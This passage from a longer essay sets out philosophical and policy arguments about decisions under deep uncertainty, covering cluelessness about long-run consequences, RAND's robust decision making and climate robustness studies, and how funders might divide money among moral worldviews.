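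Greaves's argument relies on giving equal credence to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Critics of this principle object that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, as it did with equal priors for the growth curves. She replies that the objection defeats only an unrestricted version of the principle, and that doctors and scientists could hardly interpret medical trials without some version of it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes her distinction and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks. Her treatment of the old lady still seems right, because the two stories mirror each other exactly.

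Cluelessness is harder to dismiss in what Greaves calls *complex* cases, where:

- we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend to be substantially better than those of another;
- we have some reasons to think the opposite;
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation. Charity evaluators count the deaths that its bed nets prevent, but preventing those deaths also affects population size. A child who survives adds to the population, but parents may have fewer children when more of their children survive. Even if we knew that the population would grow, we would have to weigh the strain on the environment against the value of extra lives and extra inventors. These arguments are not symmetrical, and Greaves sees no plausible principle that requires equal credences whenever the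 arguments on two sides are inconclusive.

Mogensen combines complex cluelessness with the unanimity rule. He compares the malaria charity with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which fulfils the wishes of seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. According to GiveWell's 2018 estimates, the same money spent on bed nets would do as much good as saving between two and ten young children. His argument is roughly this:

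1. Nearly all of the difference in expected value between the two donations comes from their effects on the very distant future.
2. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete that at least one admissible probability gives Make-A-Wish the higher expected value.
3. We can't rule out the unanimity rule.
4. So we can't rule out that a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the malaria charity.

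When ten trillion possible future lives are at stake, as in the earlier example of faster research, changing the chance of extinction by one in a trillion matters as much as saving ten children. Nobody can rule out that buying nets raises or lowers the chance of extinction by that much.

Mogensen concludes only that the rule would permit giving to Make-A-Wish, not that anyone should. He expects similar results for other well-supported charities, and he doubts that projects aimed directly at the distant future would do better, since there is so little evidence that they work. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty. The second premise is the weakest, because he admits he can't prove that a reasonable range of probabilities must be that wide and relies on an intuition he expects most people to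 share.

Greaves mentions a reason to doubt that cluelessness is so serious. Many other choices also involve inconclusive arguments of different kinds on each side, such as which degree to take, whether to have children or give up caffeine, and, for governments, whether to go to war. Most people accept some arbitrariness in such choices without concluding that they have no idea what to do. So either they should worry more about these choices, or donors should worry less about whether to fund malaria nets.

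### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far the decision-maker has known what the possibilities are. *Unawareness* is the failure to conceive of a relevant possibility. The designers of Castle Bravo, for example, left out the lithium-7 reaction. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), by Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, examines how to reason about unknown possibilities.

Unawareness is a problem even for rules that need no probabilities, because they compare options only across the futures people have thought of. Suppose C looks safe until the government discovers a third kind of future, in which A yields 40, B yields 50 and C loses 100. The worst results are now 0 for A, 20 for B and −100 for C, so maximin favours B. The maximum regrets are 90, 80 and 150, so minimax regret favours B too.

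DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, draws a much broader conclusion than Mogensen. He argues that people who give equal weight to everyone affected, however distant, can't compare the expected value of any strategies. His reasoning, which he restated in a 2026 summary also called *Cluelessness*, has three premises:

1. To prefer one action on these impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would judge it better.
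2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of the consequences of every action is that coarse, partly because many possibilities haven't occurred to us.

Impartial concern for everyone therefore gives us no reason to prefer one action over another. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

The unknown good and bad consequences cancel out for the old lady, but DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume they do in general, because not knowing which outweigh the others is no reason to treat them as exactly balanced. Discovering a new consideration should also change what we expect from those still undiscovered, so they would no longer balance. He adds that altruists have repeatedly found considerations that reversed the apparent value of a project, so there are probably more to find. This track record is reasonable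 evidence that unawareness matters, but it falls far short of showing that no two actions can ever be compared.

People may also fail to foresee whether the future will be good at all. The case for preventing extinction usually assumes that future lives will be worth living on average, over periods of up to ten billion years. In the preprint *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) doubts that we can know this. He grants that life has improved over time, but notes that in Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study, the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance about five years out. He also borrows Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on what people come to know, and nobody can predict future knowledge without already having it. Tetlock's study is indirect evidence, since average welfare may be easier to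 predict than politics. But forecasting good lives for ten billion years still means extrapolating far beyond anything observed.

In what Kruus calls the strong form of this ignorance, we have no more reason to expect a good distant future than a bad one. He finds that preventing extinction would then be less cost-effective than certain global health charities. This result depends on the balance being exact. Suppose there would be ten trillion future lives, either all good or all equally bad. At a credence of 50 per cent in the good future, their expected value is zero. At 51 per cent, the future is worth 200 billion good lives, and at 49 per cent it is worth minus 200 billion. Someone whose credence ranges from 49 to 51 per cent can't say whether preventing extinction is the better use of money.

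### Replies to cluelessness

Greaves describes a sceptic who thinks that rational people must have precise credences, however little evidence they have. The sceptic says that cluelessness doesn't prevent people from settling on a number and choosing the option with the highest expected value, and that they should do so. Greaves accepts that this may be correct. Lewis (2023) defends a version of this view in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. A fragile credence is a precise number that more thought or evidence could easily change. A planner might put the probability of fast change at 0.45, expect a year's study to change that number a lot, and still choose C if the choice can't wait.

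Supporters of precise credences can also argue that leaving options unranked can make a planner worse off. A planner who doesn't rank A and B might swap A for B, and then B for a version of A that is one point worse in both futures. Each swap is permissible, but the planner ends up certainly worse off than at the start. DiGiovanni replies that this follows only if people must ignore their earlier choices when they make later ones. A planner who remembers giving up A can refuse the worse version.

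He objects to precise numbers because they are arbitrary, not because they are hard to produce. This is more worrying in some cases than others. At p = 0.3, A leads C by only 3 points, so a planner who picks 0.3 when 0.35 would have been just as reasonable loses little. In the ten-trillion-lives example, an equally arbitrary choice between 49 and 51 per cent determines whether humanity's survival counts as enormously good or enormously bad. The sure-loss argument gives people a reason to have some precise credence, but it doesn't help them decide which.

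Another reply is to set aside the consequences we can't assess and compare the rest. Donors who do this can prefer malaria nets because of the children they save, and DiGiovanni notes that this approach would generally favour causes with near-term benefits. However, the answer depends on how we group the consequences. If we set aside only the later effects on population, the child's survival still counts in favour of the nets. But the child's survival is itself an effect on population, and if we treat all such effects as one group, we can't tell whether the group is good or bad overall. We would then have to set aside the child's survival too, which was the main reason for buying nets.

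*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, a response to DiGiovanni, proposes starting with the reasons for and against particular actions. This avoids having to estimate the welfare of the whole future, and it fits how people normally think about saving a child. However, it replaces the question facing a donor who wants the best total outcome. Saving a child is clearly a good reason to buy bed nets, but that donor still needs to know whether other effects outweigh it.

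A third group of critics thinks that we can foresee enough. *Clues for consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we can't tell how any single act will turn out. Suppose each act of a certain kind does 5 units of foreseeable good, and its other effects add or subtract about 1,000 units at random. For a single act, chance matters far more than the foreseeable good. But the total foreseeable good grows in proportion to the number of acts, while the random part typically grows only with the square root of that number. After 40,000 independent acts, both are about 200,000 units, and after a million, the foreseeable good is five times as large as the random part.

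This answers Lenman fairly well, but it doesn't solve the complex cases, because repetition doesn't average out systematic effects. If every net also does 6 units of harm through its effect on population, a million nets do more harm than good.

DiGiovanni accepts that people can make justified comparisons in everyday life. He thinks we can trust our judgement where we understand what produces the results and have succeeded repeatedly in similar situations, but that neither condition holds for consequences across the whole future. These conditions resemble those under which a known mechanism supports a long forecast, and they come in degrees. Researchers can measure how birth rates respond when fewer children die, which could narrow one part of Mogensen's range. Measuring whether a slightly larger population makes extinction more or less likely seems much harder.

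## How do planners search for strategies that work under many models?

In *robust decision making*, a method that researchers at the American policy institute RAND developed around 2000, the planner starts with a strategy and uses a computer to look for futures in which it fails. Analysts usually settle on a forecast first and then look for the policy that works best under it. People who believe in different models can take part in the same search for failures because they don't have to agree on probabilities before it begins.

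### The steps of the search

1. **Frame the decision.** RAND's analysts sort the problem into uncertainties outside the planner's control, actions the planner could take, relationships that link actions to results, and measures of success. For the ageing drug, future birth rates would be an uncertainty, the terms of the licence an action, the population model a relationship, and average or total welfare a measure.
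2. **Propose strategies.** These can be rough, since the later steps will expose their faults.
3. **Run each strategy through many futures.** A future is one choice of model together with one value for each uncertain quantity. The computer usually records the strategy's regret in each future.
4. **Find the conditions for failure.** The analyst looks for what the bad results have in common, such as low fertility combined with severe crowding.
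5. **Revise the strategy and repeat.** The new version has to face the old futures, and the computer searches for new ones that defeat it.
6. **Compare the trade-offs.** When time or ideas run out, the analyst shows decision-makers which futures still defeat each surviving strategy.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example from 2000, in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and both together. There were too many combinations of parameter values to try them all, so a search program picked 1,611 to represent the rest. Robalino and Lempert used probabilities only at the end, to see which ones would favour each policy. The combined policy did better than the tax alone if there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and at least a moderate chance that learning or large-scale production would make new technologies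 more attractive as they spread.

### A century of growth and pollution

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) applied the method to a long-running dispute about economic growth and the environment. Optimists expect technology to reduce pollution faster than growth adds to it, while pessimists expect growth to damage the environment beyond easy repair. The researchers asked what governments should do now if nobody can tell which side is right.

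The researchers adapted a simple model called Wonderland, which divides the world into a rich North and a poorer South. Growth in population and wealth adds to pollution, while innovation reduces the pollution from each unit of output, a process they call *decoupling*. If pollution passes a threshold that nobody can observe in advance, the environment can support less. The model has 43 input parameters, which they restricted to values that reproduce past trends and a range of published forecasts. None of the more detailed models they looked at could produce a wide enough variety of futures.

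Small differences between the rates of growth and decoupling add up over a century. If output grows by 1.8 per cent a year and decoupling runs at 1.5 per cent, pollution rises by about 30 per cent in a hundred years. If decoupling runs at 1 per cent, pollution more than doubles. The researchers used these figures to recreate two well-known scenarios, one of ordinary progress and one of social collapse, although the scenarios also differ in other assumptions. *Shaping the Future*, their 2005 article in Scientific American, reports that the two rates were nearly equal in the twentieth century.

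Each chart covers 121 futures with different combinations of growth and decoupling. In every future, the computer compared the strategy under test with 15 others on four measures, all based on the average yearly improvement in income per person and life expectancy. Two of the measures cover only the North and two cover the world, and one of each pair also includes the state of the environment. On the world measure without the environment, the twentieth century scores 2.1 per cent, and the 1930s and 1940s score less than 1 per cent. A regret of one percentage point is therefore roughly the difference between a century like the twentieth and a century in which every decade is like the 1930s and 1940s.

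The simplest strategies fix the amount of extra effort in advance:

| Strategy | Extra decoupling per year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the Course | None | Fails if growth outpaces decoupling |
| Slight Speed-Up | 1 percentage point everywhere | Fails in most of the same futures |
| Crash Effort | 2 points in the North, 4 in the South | Wasteful if decoupling would have been fast anyway |

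Slight Speed-Up looked robust on the measure that covers only income and life expectancy in the North, with little regret in almost every future. On the world measure that includes the environment, its regret was overwhelming wherever growth outpaced decoupling, and it was hardly better than doing nothing. No fixed strategy did acceptably well on all four measures across all the futures.

Lempert and colleagues then tried strategies that respond to events. One of these, No Increase, set milestones for environmental performance and was more robust than any fixed strategy, but a wider computer search found futures in which it failed. So they added a limit on costs and called the new strategy Safety Valve. Under it, governments adjust their policies every year to reach ten-year milestones, unless the cost becomes too high.

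Safety Valve performed well on all four measures in nearly all futures because it doesn't require anyone to know the decoupling rate in advance. If decoupling is fast, industry meets the milestones cheaply and never reaches the cost limit. If it is slow, costs reach the limit and industry gets more time. Slight Speed-Up does too little in futures where action is most needed, and Crash Effort does too much in futures where the problem would mostly have gone away without intervention.

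Safety Valve does poorly if innovation turns out to be extremely expensive. The researchers calculated how likely that would have to be for another strategy to be the better choice, rather than estimating how likely it is. Suppose, for illustration, that Safety Valve's regret is 3 points if innovation is extremely expensive and 0.1 otherwise, while a rival strategy's regret is 0.5 if innovation is extremely expensive and 1 otherwise. The rival has the lower expected regret only if the chance of extremely expensive innovation is above about 26 per cent. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it is below 26 per cent, and so agree to choose Safety Valve.

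The researchers did not offer Safety Valve as practical advice, because the model has too little detail and no real interest groups took part. It also had an advantage in the model, where governments keep to their own rule. Real governments might quietly drop the milestones or raise the cost limit.

### One hundred climate-economy models

Most of the futures in the RAND study came from changing the numbers in one model. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) also changed the model's structure. They built 100 models by combining five projections of population, economic growth and emissions with two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five damage functions, two of them from the meta-analysis *Few and not so far between*.

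For each of 100 models, researchers calculated the path of emissions cuts that would maximise expected welfare if that model were right. They then tested every path in every model and chose the path with the smallest maximum regret.

The chosen path ends net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. A path that maximises average welfare, with all models weighted equally, does so nearly thirty years later. About 80 per cent of the 100 candidate paths reach net zero after 2050, and 30 per cent after 2100. Under the chosen path, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and is at most 2.6°C. Across all combinations of paths and models, peak warming averages 2.6°C and can reach 5°C.

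Minimax regret favours fast emissions cuts because cutting too little usually causes more regret than cutting too much. On average, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than a model's best path causes four times as much regret as emitting that much less. The largest regret from emitting that much more is about fifteen times the largest from emitting that much less.

The highest regrets come from models in which warming slows economic growth, as in the damage function of Burke and colleagues (2015). The other four damage functions subtract a share of each year's output without affecting later growth. If climate damage takes 2 per cent of output every year, people a century from now are 2 per cent poorer than they would otherwise have been. If it lowers growth from 2 per cent a year to 1.5 per cent, they are 39 per cent poorer.

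It would be natural to attribute the whole gap of nearly thirty years to caution about the worst case, but part of it may have another cause. Rennels and colleagues also picked the candidate with the lowest *average* regret, and that path ends net emissions in 2050 too. When all models have equal weight, the lowest average regret and the highest average welfare amount to the same test. The three strategies for slow and fast change show why:

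| Strategy | Average result | Average regret | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| B | 55 | 40 | 95 |
| C | 65 | 30 | 95 |

A strategy's average result and average regret always add up to the average of the best possible results, so a higher average result means a lower average regret. The welfare and regret calculations in the climate study should therefore agree, yet their dates are nearly thirty years apart. The most likely explanation is that the welfare calculation allowed any feasible path, while the regret calculation was limited to 100 candidates, each the best for one model. That list left out compromises that are not the best for any model. The worst-case calculation used the same 100 candidates, so a wider search might have changed its date as well.

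None of the 100 paths responds to new information, so the study could not include anything like Safety Valve. It also omits climate tipping points, and both versions of the cost of cutting emissions come from the same model. They differ only in whether removing more carbon dioxide than people emit becomes possible after 2050 or after 2100. With a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to the future, the candidate paths generally cut emissions more slowly, but the robust path was still strict.

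### Choosing what is good enough in most futures

RAND's researchers often describe their aim as *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the option that is good enough in the widest range of futures. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" for settling on an acceptable option instead of searching for the best. In the example with A, B and C, the probability p of fast change lies between 0.2 and 0.7. Suppose an expected value of 50 is good enough. C reaches it for every p in the range, A for 60 per cent of the range and B for 54 per cent, so the planner chooses C. If the threshold is 75, the planner chooses A, which reaches it for only 10 per cent of the range, because B and C never do.

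The rule has no track record in long-term policy, because nobody has yet seen the long-run results of decisions made with it. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore think it must be judged on whether it seems reasonable in itself. The best argument for it is that a policy that looks ideal on someone's best-guess probabilities could be disastrous on other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. The philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence on climate change leaves the probabilities open, but would still use the best guess.

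Mogensen and Thorstad extend the argument to the unanimity rule and to the rule that compares lowest expected values, because under both rules a single admissible probability can determine the result even when most of the others support a different one.

**Counting may bring probabilities back.** Saying that A is good enough for 60 per cent of the range means treating equal stretches of the range as equally important. That looks very much like thinking every value of p between 0.2 and 0.7 is equally likely to be correct. But anyone who thinks so should give fast change a probability of 0.45, the average of those values. With that precise credence, they could simply maximise expected value, which robust satisficing was supposed to avoid. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this objection to probabilities about probabilities in general.

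One answer is that the whole range represents an incomplete opinion, and no number within it is the correct probability. According to the philosopher James Joyce, when evidence is incomplete, an equally incomplete opinion can be the right response. On this view, measuring part of the range doesn't mean giving a probability to anything. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. They point out that researchers who use these methods often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists.

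The answer also fails when planners count futures instead of using probabilities, which is their usual practice, because exactly one future will happen. Suppose a planner prefers a strategy that is good enough in 90 of 100 futures to one that is good enough in 80. This is the same as giving each future a probability of 1 per cent, scoring success as 1 and failure as 0, and maximising the expected score. Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues acknowledged a similar equivalence for their own measure of robustness in 1972.

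The objection is convincing against any rule that chooses a strategy by counting futures, but it is weaker against the search itself. A planner can learn something useful, such as that Safety Valve fails when innovation is very expensive, without counting futures. Minimax regret also doesn't depend on how many futures of each kind are listed.

A planner can care about robustness and still want the best option rather than one that is good enough. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed choosing the option with the highest expected value over the largest part of the range. In the example, C is best for 58 per cent of the range, A for 27 per cent and B for 15 per cent, so this rule also selects C. Simon's reason for satisficing was that searching takes effort, but that doesn't explain why a planner who already knows all the options should settle for less than the best.

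Mogensen and Thorstad find a better reason in voting theory, treating each admissible probability as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite and the option with the most votes wins, so similar options can split the vote. If the planner replaces C with three slightly different versions that share its 58 per cent about equally, each gets around 19 per cent and A wins with 27 per cent. Under robust satisficing, voters approve every option they find good enough, so the versions of C don't take votes from one another. This matters because planners can divide any policy into as many versions as they like.

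However, the argument works only if "good enough" means reaching a fixed threshold. RAND's analysts usually define it as having low regret, meaning that the chosen strategy won't turn out much worse than the best alternative. But adding an option can raise the regret of the others, as strategy D did for A, B and C, and so make an acceptable strategy unacceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect that made the Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it, but in that case it would add nothing to any policy's regret.

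A fixed threshold also has a serious weakness, because it ignores how badly an option fails. Suppose one strategy yields 51 in 90 per cent of futures and ends civilisation in the rest, while another yields 60 in 85 per cent and 49 in the rest. With a threshold of 50, the rule chooses the first because it passes in more futures. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as necessary but not sufficient for a good choice. Planners could then use other grounds to choose between tied options, but the rule would still have eliminated the second strategy.

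The comparison with voting also does not settle whether planners need a threshold. Approval voting may be better than naming one favourite, but voters could also use other methods, such as ranking all the candidates. Mogensen and Thorstad regard this as the main obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

### How the list shapes the answer

A computer can test a strategy only against the futures and measures that people specify. The RAND study covered an unusually wide range, but its charts only go up to average economic growth of about 5 per cent a year. That excludes both Hanson's economy that doubles every few weeks and Roodman's explosion. Someone who expects such a future has no reason to be reassured by Safety Valve passing almost every test.

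The four measures also reflect choices. They all use averages per person, so a world with twice as many people living equally well scores no higher. People who hold the total view would say the study leaves out what matters most. The measures also discount later improvements, at 2 per cent a year in the historical examples. At that rate, an improvement 300 years from now counts for about 0.25 per cent as much as the same improvement today.

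The result also depends on which strategies are considered. Wonderland represents neither education nor scientific research, so no robust strategy could include investment in them, as Lempert and colleagues acknowledge. In the climate study, a compromise path could be chosen only if it was also the best path for one of the 100 models.

Even the limits of a range can change a result. Suppose growth can be anywhere from 0 to 4 per cent and decoupling anywhere from −1 to 5 per cent, and that Stay the Course succeeds whenever decoupling is faster than growth. It succeeds in half of these futures. If an analyst considers decoupling above 3 per cent unrealistic and removes those futures, the strategy succeeds in only 28 per cent of those that remain. A technological optimist and a pessimist could each, in good faith, choose the range that seems plausible to them and get a result that supports their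 own view.

Decision rules respond differently to changes in the list of models. Adding a near-copy of a model changes counts and averages but hardly affects minimax regret. One extreme model can determine the minimax-regret choice, even though it may barely change a count. In the climate study, the only one of the five damage functions that reduces growth also produces the highest regrets. Rennels and colleagues capped the gain from warming at 500 per cent in this function because it otherwise predicted that some cold countries would eventually become thousands of times richer.

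The obvious remedy is to let people with opposing worldviews write the list together. RAND's method encourages this by letting participants add futures, strategies and measures at any stage. Adding a measure based on total welfare would take little effort. In the 2003 study, though, RAND's own experts stood in for the interest groups and also thought up the surprises that the researchers used for a final test.

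Sharing the list works well if each side considers the other's futures at least possible, but it is harder if one side finds the other's absurd. Including a future in which the economy doubles every few weeks could determine the minimax-regret choice, but leaving it out settles the dispute in favour of those who expect slow change. Planners can run the search with and without the disputed futures and publish both results. If the same strategy wins each time, they don't need to settle the dispute before they act. Rennels and colleagues did not report a run without the damage function that slows growth, so it is unclear how much their date of 2050 depends on it.

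## How should resources be divided among worldviews?

A large charitable funder can avoid some disputes that a regulator has to settle. It can fund malaria nets, hen welfare campaigns and pandemic research at the same time, even if its staff can't agree on which matters most. Karnofsky calls this policy *worldview diversification*, and it doesn't require giving each worldview an equal share of the money.

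The alternative to dividing resources is to give them all to the worldview that seems best. People diversify their savings because losing everything would ruin them, but a charitable funder that accomplishes nothing doesn't go bankrupt. Karnofsky accepts this and says his organisation aims to maximise expected good without avoiding risk for its own sake, so he needs reasons other than risk aversion to diversify.

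### The case for spreading the money

Karnofsky thinks that if his staff thought more clearly about what they already know, they could find any of several worldviews to be the best one to act on. For each worldview, some intelligent people know the arguments and still reject it. Some donors would fund work to improve the distant future even if the arguments for doing so had a 99 per cent chance of being wrong, because so much is at stake if they are right. Karnofsky instead treats the plausible worldviews as roughly similar in expected value.

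He also expects diminishing returns. In fields such as farm animal welfare or the risks of advanced AI, tens of millions of dollars a year can pay for the best opportunities, and he guesses that ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder is choosing among ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Spreading the money evenly does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while spending it all on the best worldview does 2 × 5 = 10. Spreading evenly does more good as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others.

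This calculation adds up the good done according to different worldviews, which may make no sense if they differ about values. Karnofsky's other main argument doesn't require a common scale. In it, people with different values have to agree how to use money before they know which of them will have it. Philosophers call this a *veil of ignorance*. He suggests they would agree that anyone who ends up with far more than the others should fund everybody's most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns.

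Suppose ten people each have a one-in-ten chance of getting all the money. If the winner keeps it, the winner's cause gets 2 units of good and the others get nothing, so each person can expect 0.2 units. If the winner divides it equally, every cause gets 1 unit. Sharing halves the good done for the winner's cause, but it makes the good each person can expect before the draw five times greater. This argument also relies on diminishing returns, since here ten times the money does only twice the good. If it did ten times the good, each person could expect 1 unit either way, and sharing would only remove the risk.

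Working in several fields has practical benefits too. Staff who already know a field can expand their work quickly if the field later looks more important, and they can advise donors whose best guesses differ from their own. A funder that backs ten long shots in different fields can reasonably hope for at least one success. If all ten fail, it has some evidence that its judgement is poor, which it could hardly get from the failure of a single long shot.

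### How quickly do returns have to fall?

Suppose a funder has a credence of 0.6 in one worldview and 0.4 in another. Both measure good on the same scale, and money spent on a worldview's projects does good only if that worldview is right. With *logarithmic* returns, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. If x is the share of the budget that goes to the first worldview, the expected value is, apart from a constant,

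0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x)

At the best split, moving a dollar either way no longer helps. This happens when 0.6/x = 0.4/(1 − x), so x is 0.6 and the funder should split the money 60/40.

Constant returns give a very different answer. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a donor called Jane. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming pills does five times as much good as a dollar for local soup kitchens, and 40 per cent credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she gives d per cent of her money to deworming, the expected value is

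0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This rises with d, so she should give everything to deworming, for an expected value of 340. A 60/40 split yields 308. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and equal stakes, other rates of return give answers in between:

| Returns | Best split |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 60/40 |
| Ten times the money does twice the good | 64/36 |
| Four times the money does twice the good | 69/31 |
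| Constant | 100/0 |

Diminishing returns don't justify much diversification when the stakes are very unequal. In one of the earlier comparisons, the hen campaigns did 100 times as much expected good per dollar as malaria nets. If that ratio holds at equal levels of spending, and multiplying spending by ten always doubles the good done, the malaria charity should get only about 0.14 per cent of the budget. Karnofsky agrees that a lead of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

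The best split also depends on what other donors spend. Suppose a funder has $100 million, returns are logarithmic, and other donors already spend $50 million on the worldview to which the funder assigns a credence of 0.6. That worldview should receive 60 per cent of the combined $150 million, or $90 million, so the funder should add $40 million there and give its other $60 million to the worldview it finds less likely.

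Someone who gives $100,000 a year has almost no effect on returns in a large field, so each dollar they give does about as much good as the last. This helps explain why Karnofsky recommends diversification to large funders but not to individuals giving that amount. He also doesn't recommend it to anyone who is highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### How the funder's reasoning has changed

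Karnofsky had no settled list of worldviews in 2016. Coefficient Giving now works with four, covering health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. It still mentions diminishing returns and the practical benefits, but its main argument is now that worldviews are often *incommensurable*, meaning they share no obvious scale for measuring good. Karnofsky raised this in 2016 as a complication for his expected-value argument.

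The funder now generally sets each worldview's share by how credible it finds that worldview overall. It says it has no precise formula and accepts that it won't maximise good by any single standard. It doesn't mention the veil of ignorance in its current statement.

The case for dividing resources among worldviews is weaker without the veil of ignorance. If two worldviews share no scale, no neutral measure ranks either a 60/40 split or a 100/0 split above the other. Incommensurability therefore undermines the argument for backing one worldview, but it gives no reason to divide the money. The agreement behind the veil does give a reason, because it treats the worldviews as the views of people who each have a claim to a fair share.

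### What fixed yearly budgets waste

The simplest way to divide money is to give each cause the same amount every year. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that this makes a funder's values inconsistent. The grants the funder makes and rejects imply a rate at which it trades one kind of good for another. In one of his examples, they imply that a unit of one good is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units of the other. If opportunities change the next year but the budgets don't, the grants can imply a range that doesn't overlap the first.

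The waste is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose $100 buys the following:

| | Human benefit | Animal benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Year 2 | 1 | 500 |

If the funder moves $100 from the animal budget to the human budget in year 1 and moves $100 back in year 2, human benefit rises by 1 unit and then falls by 1, so humans end up no worse off. Animal benefit falls by 50 units and then rises by 500, for a net gain of 450. Economists call a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off a *Pareto improvement*, and a funder with fixed yearly budgets can't make this one.

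One reply is that the managers of the two budgets could trade. If the human side returned only $90 in year 2, both sides would gain, with human benefit rising by 0.1 overall and animal benefit by 400. Any other repayment between $10 and $100 would also benefit both. Sempere accepts that trade could fix the problem, but regards it as a hack because the terms would depend on arbitrary facts, such as who bargains harder. He suspects that a funder would do better to decide directly how much it values each kind of good and use that exchange rate everywhere.

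In this example, though, the managers don't need to trade. The animal manager could save $100 in year 1 and spend it in year 2, which produces the same gain of 450 units, so they would refuse any repayment below $100. The waste comes from fixing the budget for each year, but the funder planned, in a passage that Sempere quotes, to create buckets of capital that could be saved for later. Trade becomes necessary when one side wants to spend money it doesn't have yet. For example, the human manager would want to borrow if $100 bought 2 units of human benefit in year 1.

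Saving, trading and exchange rates all require estimates of what money can achieve. Sempere thinks these estimates are fairly advanced for global health, at an early stage for animal welfare, and very rudimentary for the distant future. He expects better estimates would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. But if the worldviews are incommensurable, research can't establish the right exchange rate between them.

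The funder had also proposed a rougher rule, the "outlier opportunities" principle. Under this rule, the funder should do an unusually large amount of good according to one worldview if that means giving up only a modest and ordinary amount according to another. Sempere finds this inelegant, but the rule only requires judging what is unusual within each worldview, which seems much easier than comparing worldviews with each other.

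### Parliaments and bargains

If managers can trade, someone has to decide what each of them starts with. Philosophers have proposed procedures for this that use imaginary representatives of each moral theory a person finds plausible. In a *moral parliament*, each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates debate and vote.

Suppose the regulator with the ageing drug is torn between two theories. The values below follow an example that Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, uses for a different purpose:

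| | Theory 1 (51% credence) | Theory 2 (49% credence) |
|---|---|---|
| License the drug | 10 | −10 |
| License it with a tax to relieve crowding | 9 | 9 |
| Refuse | −10 | 10 |

Under majority rule, the delegates for theory 1 can license the drug without anyone else's support. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord suggest *proportional chances voting*, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. If each side votes for its favourite, the resulting lottery has an average value of 0.2 on theory 1 and −0.2 on theory 2. Both sides prefer the compromise, which is worth 9 on either theory, so they agree to vote for it.

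Without the compromise, the worldviews would have nothing to trade, and a lottery would settle a nearly irreversible decision. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar problem in which someone has 10 per cent credence that it is right to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers. One coauthor finds it plausible to leave such a choice to a lottery, while another finds it "wildly unattractive".

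The regulator could instead let the imaginary delegates bargain as if the vote were random, then choose the option most likely to win. This avoids the lottery, but if there are only two options and delegates with 49 per cent of the seats have nothing to offer the other side, they always lose.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace voting with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. Let U1(a) and U2(a) be the values of option a on the two theories, and let d be the *disagreement point*, which is what happens if the representatives can't agree. In its simplest form, the formula selects the option that maximises

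(U1(a) − U1(d)) × (U2(a) − U2(d))

An option that improves on d by 4 units for each theory scores 4 × 4 = 16, which beats the 2 × 6 = 12 scored by an option that improves on d by 2 units for one theory and 6 for the other. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version that gives representatives more bargaining power the higher the credence in their theory. Multiplying all of one theory's values by a million multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the choice doesn't change. The method therefore doesn't require a way to convert one theory's units into another's, and a theory can't dominate just because its stakes are enormous.

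However, the result depends heavily on d, the outcome if the representatives fail to agree, and because they are imaginary, there is no fact about what that outcome would be. Suppose d is a lottery for control of the whole budget, in which each theory's chance of winning equals the credence in it. Lloyd considers someone with 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health, and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. The health theory values health spending in proportion to its square root, which makes it averse to risk. Its representative would accept as little as 36 per cent of the money for certain to avoid a 40 per cent chance of getting nothing. The formula then gives health half the budget instead of 60 per cent. If an organisation used this method, advocates could gain by making their worldview look more willing to gamble than it is.

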